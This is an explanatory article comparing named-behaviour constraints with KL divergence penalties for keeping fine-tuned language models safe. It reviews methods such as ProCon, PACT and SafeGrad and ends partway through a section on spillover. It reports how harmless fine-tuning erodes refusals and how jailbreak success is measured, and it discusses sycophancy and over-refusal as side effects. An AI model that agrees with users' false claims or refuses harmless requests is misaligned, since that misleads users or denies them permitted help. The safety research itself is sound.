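# What named-behaviour constraints leave unprotected during fine-tuning

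## Fine-tuning an aligned model and two ways to hold its behaviour in place

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune on clinical notes, or a software company on old support tickets. Both would normally start from an aligned model, which its developers have already trained to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests and answer honestly. Fine-tuning can alter these behaviours. Researchers have tried two broad kinds of protection. One limits how much each of a chosen set of behaviours may worsen. The other penalises every change in the model's answers, including changes nobody specified in advance.

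### What happens in fine-tuning

A language model takes a prompt $x$ and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer $y$ gives the probability of the whole answer, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. After training on web text, a model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, followed by text about gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Developers need several more rounds of training to turn such a model into an assistant.

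In supervised fine-tuning, those rounds use prompts paired with written answers. Training lowers the task loss

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x_j),$$

which falls as the model gives more probability to the written answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scoring program or a second model rates them, and each update makes the highly rated ones more likely. The choice between the two can matter a good deal for everything outside the training set. Lambert describes an experiment in which models learned to navigate city streets by compass directions and then had to use left and right instead. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the altered task from 80.8% to 91.8%. Supervised training cut it to 1.3%.

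Many people who fine-tune never touch the original parameters. They train a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to some of the model's weight matrices. If a layer normally computes $W_0x$, the adapted layer computes

$$h = W_0x + UVx,$$

where $W_0$ stays frozen and $U$ and $V$ are two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, an adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000 trainable numbers, against nearly 17 million in $W_0$. Adapters are easy to share: Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models of this kind from the public site Hugging Face. They are also easy to switch off, which brings back the original model. That original, frozen as it stood before fine-tuning, is the reference model, and both kinds of guard compare the new model with it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and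 colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, point out that running the same text once more with the adapter disabled gives the comparison at little cost in memory.

### Why one task disturbs another

A small adapter does not make for a contained change. The term $UVx$ enters the calculation for every input that passes through the layer, whether or not it has anything to do with the task. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, works out what a single training step on one example $x_u$ does to the model's log-probabilities on some other input $x_o$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the change is approximately

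$$\Delta(x_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u).$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's prediction on the training example and the target answer. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the two inputs are by how much the network's outputs for them depend on the same parameters. $\mathcal{A}$ adjusts for what the model already predicts on $x_o$. Ren illustrates this with a network that reads handwritten digits. After one update on a "4", the network assigned more probability to "4" when given a "9", while its predictions for a "0" barely changed.

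The digits a network treats as similar mostly look similar to people too. Nobody has an equivalent intuition for whether answering support tickets resembles correcting a user's false belief, so it is hard to guess a language task's side effects by reading its data.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can greatly weaken a model's safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, made aligned chat models less safe, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety weakened more in some categories of harm than in others. In a review of earlier experiments of this sort, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports that refusals dropped sharply within the first five training steps. For *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on only 100 harmless examples, and in one test chose the 100 whose training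 signal conflicted least with safety. Attacks on the resulting models still succeeded more than 52% of the time.

### Limits on a list of behaviours

The obvious response is to tell the training procedure what it must not break. A named-behaviour constraint does this for one chosen behaviour, and a list of $n$ of them gives the problem

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_k(\theta) \le \varepsilon_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, n.$$

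$D_k$ measures how much behaviour $k$ has worsened relative to the reference model, and $\varepsilon_k$ is how much worsening the developer will accept.

Each $D_k$ needs a dataset and a score. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, take a set of prompts with safe answers and calculate, for each pair $(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{y}_i)$,

$$\Delta_i(\theta) = \log \pi_{\theta_0}(\tilde{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i) - \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i),$$

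where $\theta_0$ is the reference model. A positive value means that fine-tuning has made the safe answer less likely. A value of 0.1, the threshold in their main experiments, corresponds to the answer losing about a tenth of its original probability. The standard constraint caps the average of these values; they prefer to cap the share of examples that go over the threshold. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, write out the case of a longer list, with a separate minimum score for every constrained objective.

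Suppose the list contains only refusal of harmful requests. Two fine-tuned models do equally well on the task and refuse equally often, but when a user insists that the Second World War ended in 1944, one corrects the user and the other agrees. The formula gives them the same score because it has no term for agreement with false claims. If the support transcripts are full of agreeable replies, the model that agrees may even have the lower task loss, and training will then favour it.

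The enumeration problem is that a list of constraints places no limit on an unlisted property, meaning any trait that no constraint or test in the run names. A developer who thinks of agreement with false claims can add it to the list, along with another dataset, score and threshold, but can't add a trait that nobody has thought of. Yoshida and colleagues define side-effect misalignment as a change that falls outside the explicit aim of the fine-tuning data and shows up only when somebody evaluates the finished model, and they call safety benchmarks "incomplete by construction".

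Their own test set shows how easily this happens. They cite earlier findings that fine-tuning can increase sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and make a model less ready to admit what it does not know. Their 1,523 test prompts cover thirteen categories, from violence to copyright infringement, but they score every category only on whether the model complies with a harmful request, so a model that had become sycophantic could still pass all of them.

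### A cost on every change

A divergence penalty starts from the model's whole output distribution and needs no list of traits:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Q$ is a chosen collection of prompts. KL (for Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

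$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{R(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Go back to the user who says 1944, and allow only two replies, a correction and an agreement. The reference model corrects the user 90% of the time. The fine-tuned model does so 60% of the time. The divergence of the new model from the reference is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.243 + 0.555 = 0.31 \text{ nats}.$$

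Nobody had to mention sycophancy to get that number.

KL divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two distributions changes the result, in this case to 0.23 nats. The two results differ more when the reference model almost never shows the behaviour. If the reference model agreed with the false date once in a thousand times and the new model did so half the time, the formula above would give 2.76 nats and the swapped version 0.69. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning most often uses the order in the formula above. This order heavily penalises answers that the new model favours and the reference model finds improbable, and trainers can estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the new model and averaging the difference in log-probability.

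The divergence on a prompt is zero only when the two models give every possible answer the same probability. Refusal rate, length, tone and expressed doubt all depend on those probabilities, so zero divergence leaves them all unchanged on that prompt. But the penalty also discourages changes the developer wants, because it is, as Kaczér and colleagues describe it, "agnostic to the type of behavior change". According to *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), a strong enough KL term on all tokens stops the model from improving at its task.

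Developers can use both guards in one run. Li and colleagues keep a KL term in the objective alongside their list of minimum scores. They also use Lagrange multipliers, a standard method, to turn each minimum into a weighted term in the objective, so hard limits and penalties are to some extent mathematically interchangeable. It is more useful to distinguish the guards by what they measure.

### Which outputs, and on which prompts

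The divergence penalty measures changes only on prompts in the collection $Q$. If $Q$ contains only arithmetic problems, the model can become arbitrarily agreeable about 1944 without increasing the penalty. Every guard therefore requires two separate choices, which features of the output to hold and which prompts to hold them on, and a divergence penalty settles only the first.

Prompts from the new task are the easiest to use because they are already available, and Kaczér and colleagues compute their KL penalty on the training data. A result reported by Lambert gives this choice some support. Across several kinds of training, divergence measured only on the new task's prompts closely tracked how much a model forgot of its earlier tasks ($R^2 = 0.96$). However, this correlation concerns lost skills and doesn't show what happens to honesty or tone.

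Safety prompts are another option. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes a KL term on safety data, on the grounds that the reference model's full distribution contains far more information than a single written refusal. Narrower guards also use safety prompts. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) holds selected internal features steady on harmful prompts, and *Two to Tango* (2026) pairs safety prompts with written safe answers. The method in *Two to Tango* would work with any other pool of examples, including answers to old tasks, so the choice of prompts is largely independent of the rest of the method.

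General prompts cast the widest net. Kaczér and colleagues mix everyday instructions into the training data, in one version with answers from an existing dataset and in another with answers that the reference model itself generates. The version with generated answers is a divergence penalty in disguise. When $y$ comes from the reference model, the average training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(\pi_{\theta_0}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

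and the entropy $H$ of the frozen model is a constant, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence (in the swapped order). With one sampled answer per prompt the estimate is noisy, but it pulls in the same direction.

| What the guard acts on | Safety prompts | Task prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a written answer | Entesari and Fazlyab; *Two to Tango* | – | Kaczér and colleagues, dataset answers |
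| Selected tokens or internal features | Peng and colleagues | *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* | – |
| Whole output distribution | *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* | Kaczér and colleagues, KL penalty | Kaczér and colleagues, reference-model answers |

A KL term on safety prompts would detect a change in the tone of refusals but miss the new agreeableness about 1944. A KL term on general prompts would detect that agreeableness if the prompts included some from users with mistaken beliefs. It might help even without them, because a protective update can affect other behaviour through shared parameters, just as a damaging one does. Only experiments can show how far that effect extends.

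Three questions are in dispute. The first is whether unlisted properties change while the listed ones stay fixed. If they rarely did, the enumeration problem would matter little in practice. The second is whether constraining one behaviour protects others, so that a model held to its original standard on refusal also keeps its honesty and its manner. The third is whether a divergence penalty computed on a limited set of prompts restrains the model on all the others, and how much of the new task the model fails to learn as a result.

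## The case for constraining behaviours by name

Suppose a bank fine-tunes an aligned model to write short, formal letters to its customers. The model's replies must get shorter, its tone more formal and its vocabulary closer to the bank's own. A divergence penalty discourages all of these changes, even though the bank wants them. But the bank can't accept a model that helps somebody fake a loan application. If the bank can name that behaviour, it can measure and limit it while leaving the model free to learn the rest of the job.

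Outsiders can also check a limit of this kind. A regulator who knows nothing about the training can test the claim that at most 5% of a fixed set of harmful requests receive a harmful answer. A KL divergence is much harder to interpret. The 0.31 nats that came from fewer corrections of a false date could equally come from a model opening 60% of its replies with "Certainly" instead of 90%.

There is also an empirical argument. Refusal seems to depend on a small part of what a model computes, so a narrow constraint might preserve it without much reducing performance on the new task. Most methods built on this idea sharply reduce harmful answers. But their tests cover little besides harmful answers and task scores, and even the harm scores can be misleading when the model is broken.

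### Holding a direction inside the network

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Earlier interpretability research found a direction in the space of hidden states that strongly affects refusal. Pushing the hidden states along this direction can make a model refuse, and removing the direction from them makes the model more likely to comply.

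Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, find this direction by running two sets of instructions through the model, one malicious and one benign. At each layer $l$ they average the hidden states of the final token over each set and subtract:

$$r^{(l)} = \mu^{(l)}_{\text{malicious}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{benign}}.$$

They then scaled the result to length one. They repeated the calculation at intervals during fine-tuning and found that the direction drifted. They measured the drift as the cosine of the angle between the new direction and the original, which is 1 if the direction has not changed and 0 if the two are perpendicular. In all three models, the drift was sharpest in the first epoch (the first pass through the training data) and strong in the deep layers, close to the output.

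Their method, ProCon (short for projection constraint), starts by recording how far each hidden state extends along the refusal direction before fine-tuning. For token $j$ of a training answer, with hidden state $x_j^{(l)}$, this is the single number $z_0 = r^{(l)\top} x_j^{(l)}$. As the model changes, the same calculation gives a new value $z_t$, and training charges for the difference:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l}\sum_{j} \big|z_t^{(l)}(j) - z_0^{(l)}(j)\big|\Big].$$

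The penalty therefore constrains one number per token in each layer. A hidden state can move any distance at right angles to $r$ without increasing the penalty, which is what a developer wants when the model has to learn a new task. But if deference to the user or a habit of hedging lies in those other directions, ProCon does nothing to preserve it.

The model is less free to learn than this suggests. A strong penalty throughout training ($\alpha$ of 1 or 2) made the models safer, but they learned the task less well. With a weak penalty ($\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2) they kept their gains on the task, but the protection was uneven, and on LLaMA3-8B the share of successful attacks fell only from 71.3% to 62.7%. Du and colleagues avoided this trade-off by applying the strong penalty during a warm-up, then removing it for ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. The two LLaMA models needed about four epochs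 of warm-up and Qwen2-7B about sixteen. On LLaMA3-8B, this reduced the share of successful attacks to 37.9%.

Adding 1,000 safety examples brought it down to 9.2% and halved the warm-up. Ordinary training data are nearly all benign, so they lie on one side of the refusal direction, and Du and colleagues argue that examples from the other side strengthen the penalty's signal. On LLaMA2-7B, attack success was 61.2% with no protection, 35.3% with the examples alone, 20.5% with the warm-up penalty alone and 12.9% with both. The combination also worked when 100 of the training examples taught the model to comply with malicious instructions, with attack success at 15.2%, compared with 67.1% without protection.

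A single direction may be too simple a picture of refusal. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, follow research that describes refusal as a cone spanned by several directions. They keep the original parameters frozen and train small modules that edit a hidden state $h$ into a new one, $\tilde{h}$. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{geom}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{h} - h)\big\|^2,$$

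where $P_{\text{ref}}$ picks out the part of the edit that lies in the space of refusal directions. As a stress test, they fine-tuned models on just ten harmful examples. An ordinary adapter left Llama-3.1-8B open to 70.5% of the attacks in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and RefusalGuard cut this to 0.9%. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 67.0% with RefusalGuard and 76.0% with the adapter. Asif and Amiri call such losses modest. Nine points is a lot for a method whose selling point is that it leaves the rest of the model alone, although some of the gap may come from using hidden-state edits instead of an adapter.

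### Holding fifty tokens

PACT, the method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looks for refusal in the model's output. Its researchers first had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an aligned model, answer a set of harmful questions. They then fed those answers, token by token, to both the aligned model and the base model from which its developers had made it. At each position $t$ they compared the probability that the two models gave to every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and averaged the difference:

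$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big].$$

Tokens with a high $d(v)$ are the ones that alignment made more likely. The top ten include "I", "'m", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant".

To see whether these tokens matter, the researchers raised the scores of the top fifty in the base model at every step of an answer. Attack success dropped from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising fifty random tokens had almost no effect, and blocking the safety tokens increased attack success to 41.5%. It isn't surprising that a model refuses more when tokens like "I" and "cannot" are made more likely. The experiment covered only harmful prompts, so it didn't measure how often the boosted model would refuse harmless ones.

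During fine-tuning, PACT compares the new model with the reference model on the chosen set $S$ of safety tokens only:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{v \in S} q_t(v)\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}, \qquad q_t(v) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,d(v).$$

Here $p_t$ is the new model's distribution over the safety tokens and $T$ is the set of positions in the training answer. The factor $d(v)$ gives more weight to tokens that alignment affected more. The penalty has the form of a KL divergence, but it doesn't apply to changes among the other tokens in the vocabulary.

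The researchers then ran into a problem with the reference model itself. Suppose a training example pairs a harmful request with an answer that begins "Sure, here is how". The reference model has to predict the next token after those words, and having read them it is less inclined to refuse. Matching its confidence at that point preserves very little. PACT therefore runs the reference model a second time with the user's prompt removed, and mixes the two sets of scores:

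$$z_{\text{mix}} = (1 - c_t)\,z_{\text{full}} + c_t\,z_{\text{no prompt}}.$$

The weight $c_t$ increases when the new model spreads its probability over more of the safety tokens than the prompt-free reference does. The researchers take this as a sign that the new model's refusal is weakening. The weight decreases later in the answer, because a refusal is usually settled within the first few words.

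In the main experiments, 500 of the 5,000 training examples were harmful. After ordinary training on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 94.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. With PACT, it gave unsafe answers to 29.5%, and its accuracy in mathematics was 80.9%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training.

Most of this effect seems to come from the prompt-free reference rather than the choice of fifty tokens, according to the researchers' own breakdown. On a topic-classification task with the same share of harmful data, a KL penalty on the full vocabulary left the HarmBench figure at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to safety tokens lowered it to 69.0%, weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%, and adding the prompt-free reference lowered it to 10.5%. Restricting the penalty helped more on StrongREJECT, where the figure fell from 36.7% to 25.9%. Task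 accuracy stayed between 88.5% and 89.3%. The researchers did not test the full-vocabulary penalty with the prompt-free reference, so that combination might have done just as well.

### Removing the part of an update that conflicts

ProCon and PACT add a charge to the loss and let training find a balance. SafeGrad intervenes in the training step. It comes from Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, whose subtitle is *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. A gradient is the direction in parameter space in which a loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the parameters the opposite way. SafeGrad calculates two gradients at every step, $g_{\text{task}}$ from the user's data and $g_{\text{safe}}$ from a small set of safety prompts. If their dot product is negative, a step that improves the task will make safety worse. SafeGrad then subtracts the conflicting part:

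$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}.$$

For example, if a model has only two parameters, with $g_{\text{task}} = (-3, 4)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (1, 0)$, the dot product is $-3$ and the formula gives $g'_{\text{task}} = (0, 4)$. The task can still change the second parameter without restriction, but it no longer moves the first one against safety. The final update adds the safety gradient with a weight $\rho$, which also moves the model towards its original behaviour on the safety prompts.

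SafeGrad's safety loss is a KL term, and it protects a named behaviour only because all its prompts are about safety. Ten such prompts were enough to protect it. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe replies to 4.6% of test prompts, compared with 31.5% when the safety loss used only written refusals. SafeGrad also worked much better than rival methods on heavily contaminated data. When a quarter of the training examples were harmful, 4.2% of replies were unsafe with SafeGrad, compared with 37.5% when safety examples were mixed into the training data instead. SafeGrad used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning.

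The surgery can remove only the part of the user's gradient that opposes the safety gradient. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients as $-0.16$ when all the user's data were harmful, $-0.05$ when a quarter were, and $0.02$ when none were. With harmless data, there was on average no conflict to remove, but such data can still weaken refusal. In that case, the protection has to come from the added safety gradient.

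Something similar should apply to unlisted properties. Suppose support transcripts teach a model to agree that the Second World War ended in 1944. There is no particular reason to expect the gradient from those transcripts to oppose one calculated from requests for weapons. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the constraint blocks none of the harmful lesson.

### A limit for every example

Entesari and Fazlyab's cap on the share of examples over a threshold can still let a handful of requests get dangerous answers. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, set a limit for each example instead. Their safety problem is

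$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x_h}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} \pi_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x_u) \ge \varepsilon_U & \text{for every unsafe prompt } x_u,\\ \pi_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x_h) \le \varepsilon_H & \text{for every safe prompt } x_h. \end{cases}$$

In this experiment, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a helpful but unsafe model. The method combines a short list of constraints with a divergence penalty, which is meant to preserve helpfulness by keeping the trained model close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on safe prompts.

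To solve the problem, Hounie and colleagues give each example its own multiplier $\lambda_i$, a number that sets how hard training pushes on that example. Let $v_i$ be the amount by which example $i$ exceeds its limit, negative if it is within the limit. The loss gains a term

$$\alpha\Big(v_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{2\alpha}\Big)_+^2 - \frac{\lambda_i^2}{4\alpha},$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Differentiating shows that the example's constraint enters the update with weight $\max(0,\ \lambda_i + 2\alpha v_i)$. For every batch, the algorithm calculates the violations, raises $\lambda_i$ where an example is over its limit, lowers it where the example is within, and then updates the model. An example that stays over its limit attracts more and more pressure. One that the model handles easily soon has a weight of zero and stops interfering with everything else.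 A constraint on the average has a single multiplier, so it pushes equally hard on both.

Some limits may be impossible to meet, perhaps because an annotator labelled the example wrongly. A relaxed version lets example $i$ exceed its limit by $u_i$, with a penalty of $\beta u_i^2$.

The starting model was a Llama-7B that followed instructions and refused none of the harmful test prompts. The experiment therefore shows that constraints can teach a model to refuse, but not that they can preserve refusal in a model that already has it. After training with pointwise limits, the model refused 99.8% of harmful prompts, and a separate classifier rated 96.6% of its replies harmless, up from 29.9%. On ordinary instructions, a judge preferred its answers to the starting model's 45.0% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. With a constraint on the average, set strictly enough to reach 100% refusal,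 that figure was 41.2%. The pointwise limits helped most on the hard cases. Among the worst 5% of test examples, the mean constraint value was 0.09, compared with 0.31 for the average constraint.

A limit can also work perfectly on the training examples but have little effect on others. With a different safety dataset, Hounie and colleagues found that pointwise limits changed how likely unsafe responses were in training but barely changed the held-out results.

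### How one entry leads to another

The second constraint in that problem, the cap on refusing safe prompts, is there because of the first. A model rewarded for refusing every unsafe prompt can easily comply by refusing more of everything. Hounie and colleagues describe over-refusal as a common side effect of safety tuning and constrain it for that reason.

The new entry can also miss some over-refusal, because its safe prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Over-refusal is most likely on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and a model can answer every ordinary instruction and still refuse these. Hounie and colleagues cite two of the test sets built for this problem, but their own evaluation measures how likely refusals are on Alpaca prompts and the quality of ordinary answers.

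Their experiment with software tools shows the same kind of trade-off between two behaviours that were both on the list. The model had to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for missing information and saying that the available tools could not do the job. With average constraints, Llama-3.2-1B had an F1 score of 87.1 out of 100 for recognising impossible requests but only 60.2 for asking follow-up questions. F1 counts both missed cases and false alarms. With pointwise limits, the scores were 79.1 and 77.2. It seems that a model pushed to recognise impossible requests will sometimes call a request impossible when it should have asked a question.

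The other methods have no constraint on over-refusal. Du and colleagues mention that too much safety data can make a model turn away benign instructions, but the published tests of ProCon, PACT and SafeGrad contain no harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Measuring task accuracy can reveal some over-refusal, since a model that refused everything would fail at mathematics. But a model that refused only questions about medicines or knives could score full marks on both mathematics and safety.

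### What the scores leave out

These methods achieve strong results on the behaviours they measure. Each pair of figures below gives the score without the method, then with it.

| Method | Model | Unsafe replies or successful attacks (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCon with warm-up and safety examples | LLaMA2-7B | 61.2 → 12.9 | 66.0 → 67.0 |
| | LLaMA3-8B | 71.3 → 9.2 | 76.6 → 76.2 |
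| | Qwen2-7B | 69.1 → 17.6 | 75.0 → 76.0 |
| PACT | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5 → 29.5 | 81.7 → 80.9 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 → 0.0 | 75.6 → 75.8 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 77.0 → 4.0 | 46.4 → 44.2 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 86.0 → 14.5 | 75.7 → 79.8 |
| SafeGrad | Gemma-3-4B | 49.4 → 4.0 | 94.3 → 93.7 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 53.1 → 2.9 | 94.7 → 94.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5 → 5.8 | 95.3 → 95.0 |
| RefusalGuard | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 → 0.9 | 76.0 → 67.0 |
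| | Gemma-2-9B | 69.0 → 1.3 | 70.5 → 60.4 |
| Pointwise limits | Llama-7B | 70.1 → 3.4 | 50.0 → 45.0 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the prompts, judges and training data differ. ProCon's task is verbal reasoning, and its safety score averages results on two sets of malicious instructions and four kinds of jailbreak (prompts that try to trick a model out of refusing). The PACT rows pair GSM8K with HarmBench. The SafeGrad rows pair sentiment classification with harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, averaged over five levels of contamination. For pointwise limits, the "task score" is the share of comparisons the model won against its starting point.

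None of these experiments tested sycophancy, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right) or character (its stable pattern of values, tone and dispositions across topics). Hounie and colleagues mention calibration as one way in which two models with the same preference accuracy might still differ, but they didn't measure it. Their comparison of ordinary answers comes closest to a test of manner. A judge that picks the better of two answers might mark down a rude one, but it might also reward a flattering one, and the win rate doesn't show which happened.

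Refusal scores can also be unreliable because fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges don't grade reliably. The choice of benchmark and judge can therefore affect whether fine-tuning appears to have made a model less safe.

The error can go in either direction. Du and colleagues count an attack as a failure only if the reply contains one of a set of harmless phrases, so gibberish counts as a success for the attacker. The PACT and SafeGrad experiments used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, and it may well rate the same gibberish as safe because it contains nothing harmful. A model that has lost the ability to answer at all could therefore be scored as dangerous by the phrase list and safe by the classifier. Hounie and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it opens with a phrase such as "I'm sorry"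 or "I cannot", whatever comes next. Both they and Du and colleagues add a second, model-based judge, which guards against the crudest mistakes.

Two measures of refusal can disagree badly even when the model's replies aren't gibberish. Asif and Amiri report that Llama-3.1-8B with RefusalGuard refused 99.2% of the time on AdvBench. They also report a figure of 21% for the same model and benchmark, apparently the share of replies given the maximum harmfulness rating of 5. The two figures can't both be right if "refused" has its usual meaning. A developer auditing refusal would have to decide which to believe before choosing a threshold.

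### Whether the list can grow

Defenders of named constraints have a good reply to most of these objections, which is that the missing behaviours can be added. Researchers noticed over-refusal, built tests for it and included it in the training problem. They could do the same for coherence by counting a refusal only if the answer is readable, and for sycophancy by scoring how reliably a model corrects false dates.

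Adding entries to the list need not take much computing time. Pointwise limits require storing one extra number per example for each constraint, and Hounie and colleagues found no noticeable increase in training time when they used the method to rank search results. A longer list would also be easy to share, because once somebody has written a good test for sycophancy, every later developer can use it.

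The entries do conflict with each other and with the task. When Hounie and colleagues relaxed their limits enough to bring the win rate back to 49.9%, refusal of harmful prompts fell to 21.0%. But this loss is visible, and defenders can fairly say that making developers look at such trade-offs is a strength of the approach.

It is harder to see how the right behaviours would get onto the list in time. Users notice at once when a model refuses a harmless question, and they often complain, but a user whose mistake the model confirms leaves satisfied and is unlikely to report it.

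## The case for penalising every departure from the original model

A divergence penalty also covers changes that no user reports. Such changes are likely because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, tends to alter behaviour well outside the training examples. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits every change in the model's behaviour on a prompt if the KL divergence on that prompt is small, though for answers of ordinary length it has to be very small.

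### A model with two parameters

This illustration uses a model simple enough to work out by hand, whose output on an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. Fine-tuning has to raise the output on the training input $(1,1)$ by 1. The developer wants the outputs on two other inputs to stay the same. The input $(1,0)$ stands for a dangerous request that the model should refuse, and $(0,1)$ stands for a user who gets a date wrong and whom the model should correct.

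If the parameters change by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the output on the training input changes by $d_1 + d_2$. Gradient descent finds $(0.5, 0.5)$, the smallest update that makes this sum equal 1. The outputs on the refusal and correction inputs each change by 0.5, although neither input was in the training data.

Now suppose the developer lists refusal and holds the output on $(1,0)$ fixed. Then $d_1$ must be zero and $d_2$ alone must produce the change the task requires, so the update becomes $(0,1)$. The model learns the task and refuses exactly as before, but its output on the unlisted input changes by 1, twice as much as with no protection.

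A penalty on both changes gives a different problem:

$$\min_{d_1, d_2}\; (d_1 + d_2 - 1)^2 + \lambda\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2), \qquad \text{with solution} \quad d_1 = d_2 = \frac{1}{2 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the outputs on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each move by one third, and the output on the training input rises by only two thirds of what the task requires. This update is the unprotected one scaled down, so the developer could have had the same result by stopping training early. In this model the changes on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ add up to the change on $(1,1)$, so no method can learn the task without changing at least one of them.

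Adding a third parameter removes the conflict if it affects the output on the training input, now $(1,1,1)$, but not on the other two inputs, now $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The update $(0,0,1)$ then fits the training input with no side effects. Ordinary gradient descent instead finds the smallest update that fits the training input, $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. Holding only refusal fixed gives $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Penalising changes to both other outputs leads to $(0,0,1)$, the only update for which the training loss and the penalty are both zero.

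| | Change on the training input | Change in refusal (listed) | Change in correction (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parameters, no guard | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two parameters, refusal held fixed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two parameters, penalty on both | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Three parameters, no guard | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Three parameters, refusal held fixed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Three parameters, penalty on both | 1 | 0 | 0 |

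Penalising every departure from the original model is most attractive when the model can learn the task in more than one way. Otherwise, the penalty mostly slows learning.

The numbers also depend on how the unlisted behaviour relates to the listed one. Suppose the unlisted input in the two-parameter model were $(1, 0.2)$, which is close to the input for refusal. The output for that input would change by 0.6 with no constraint and by 0.2 with refusal held fixed. Constraining one behaviour can therefore protect or harm another, depending on which parameters they share.

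### Why gradient descent spills over

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that gradient descent can disturb other behaviour, even though a language model's billions of parameters might seem to leave plenty to spare. They define "spillover" as an unintended change in a model's outputs on inputs outside the fine-tuning set, and measure it as half the average squared change in those outputs.

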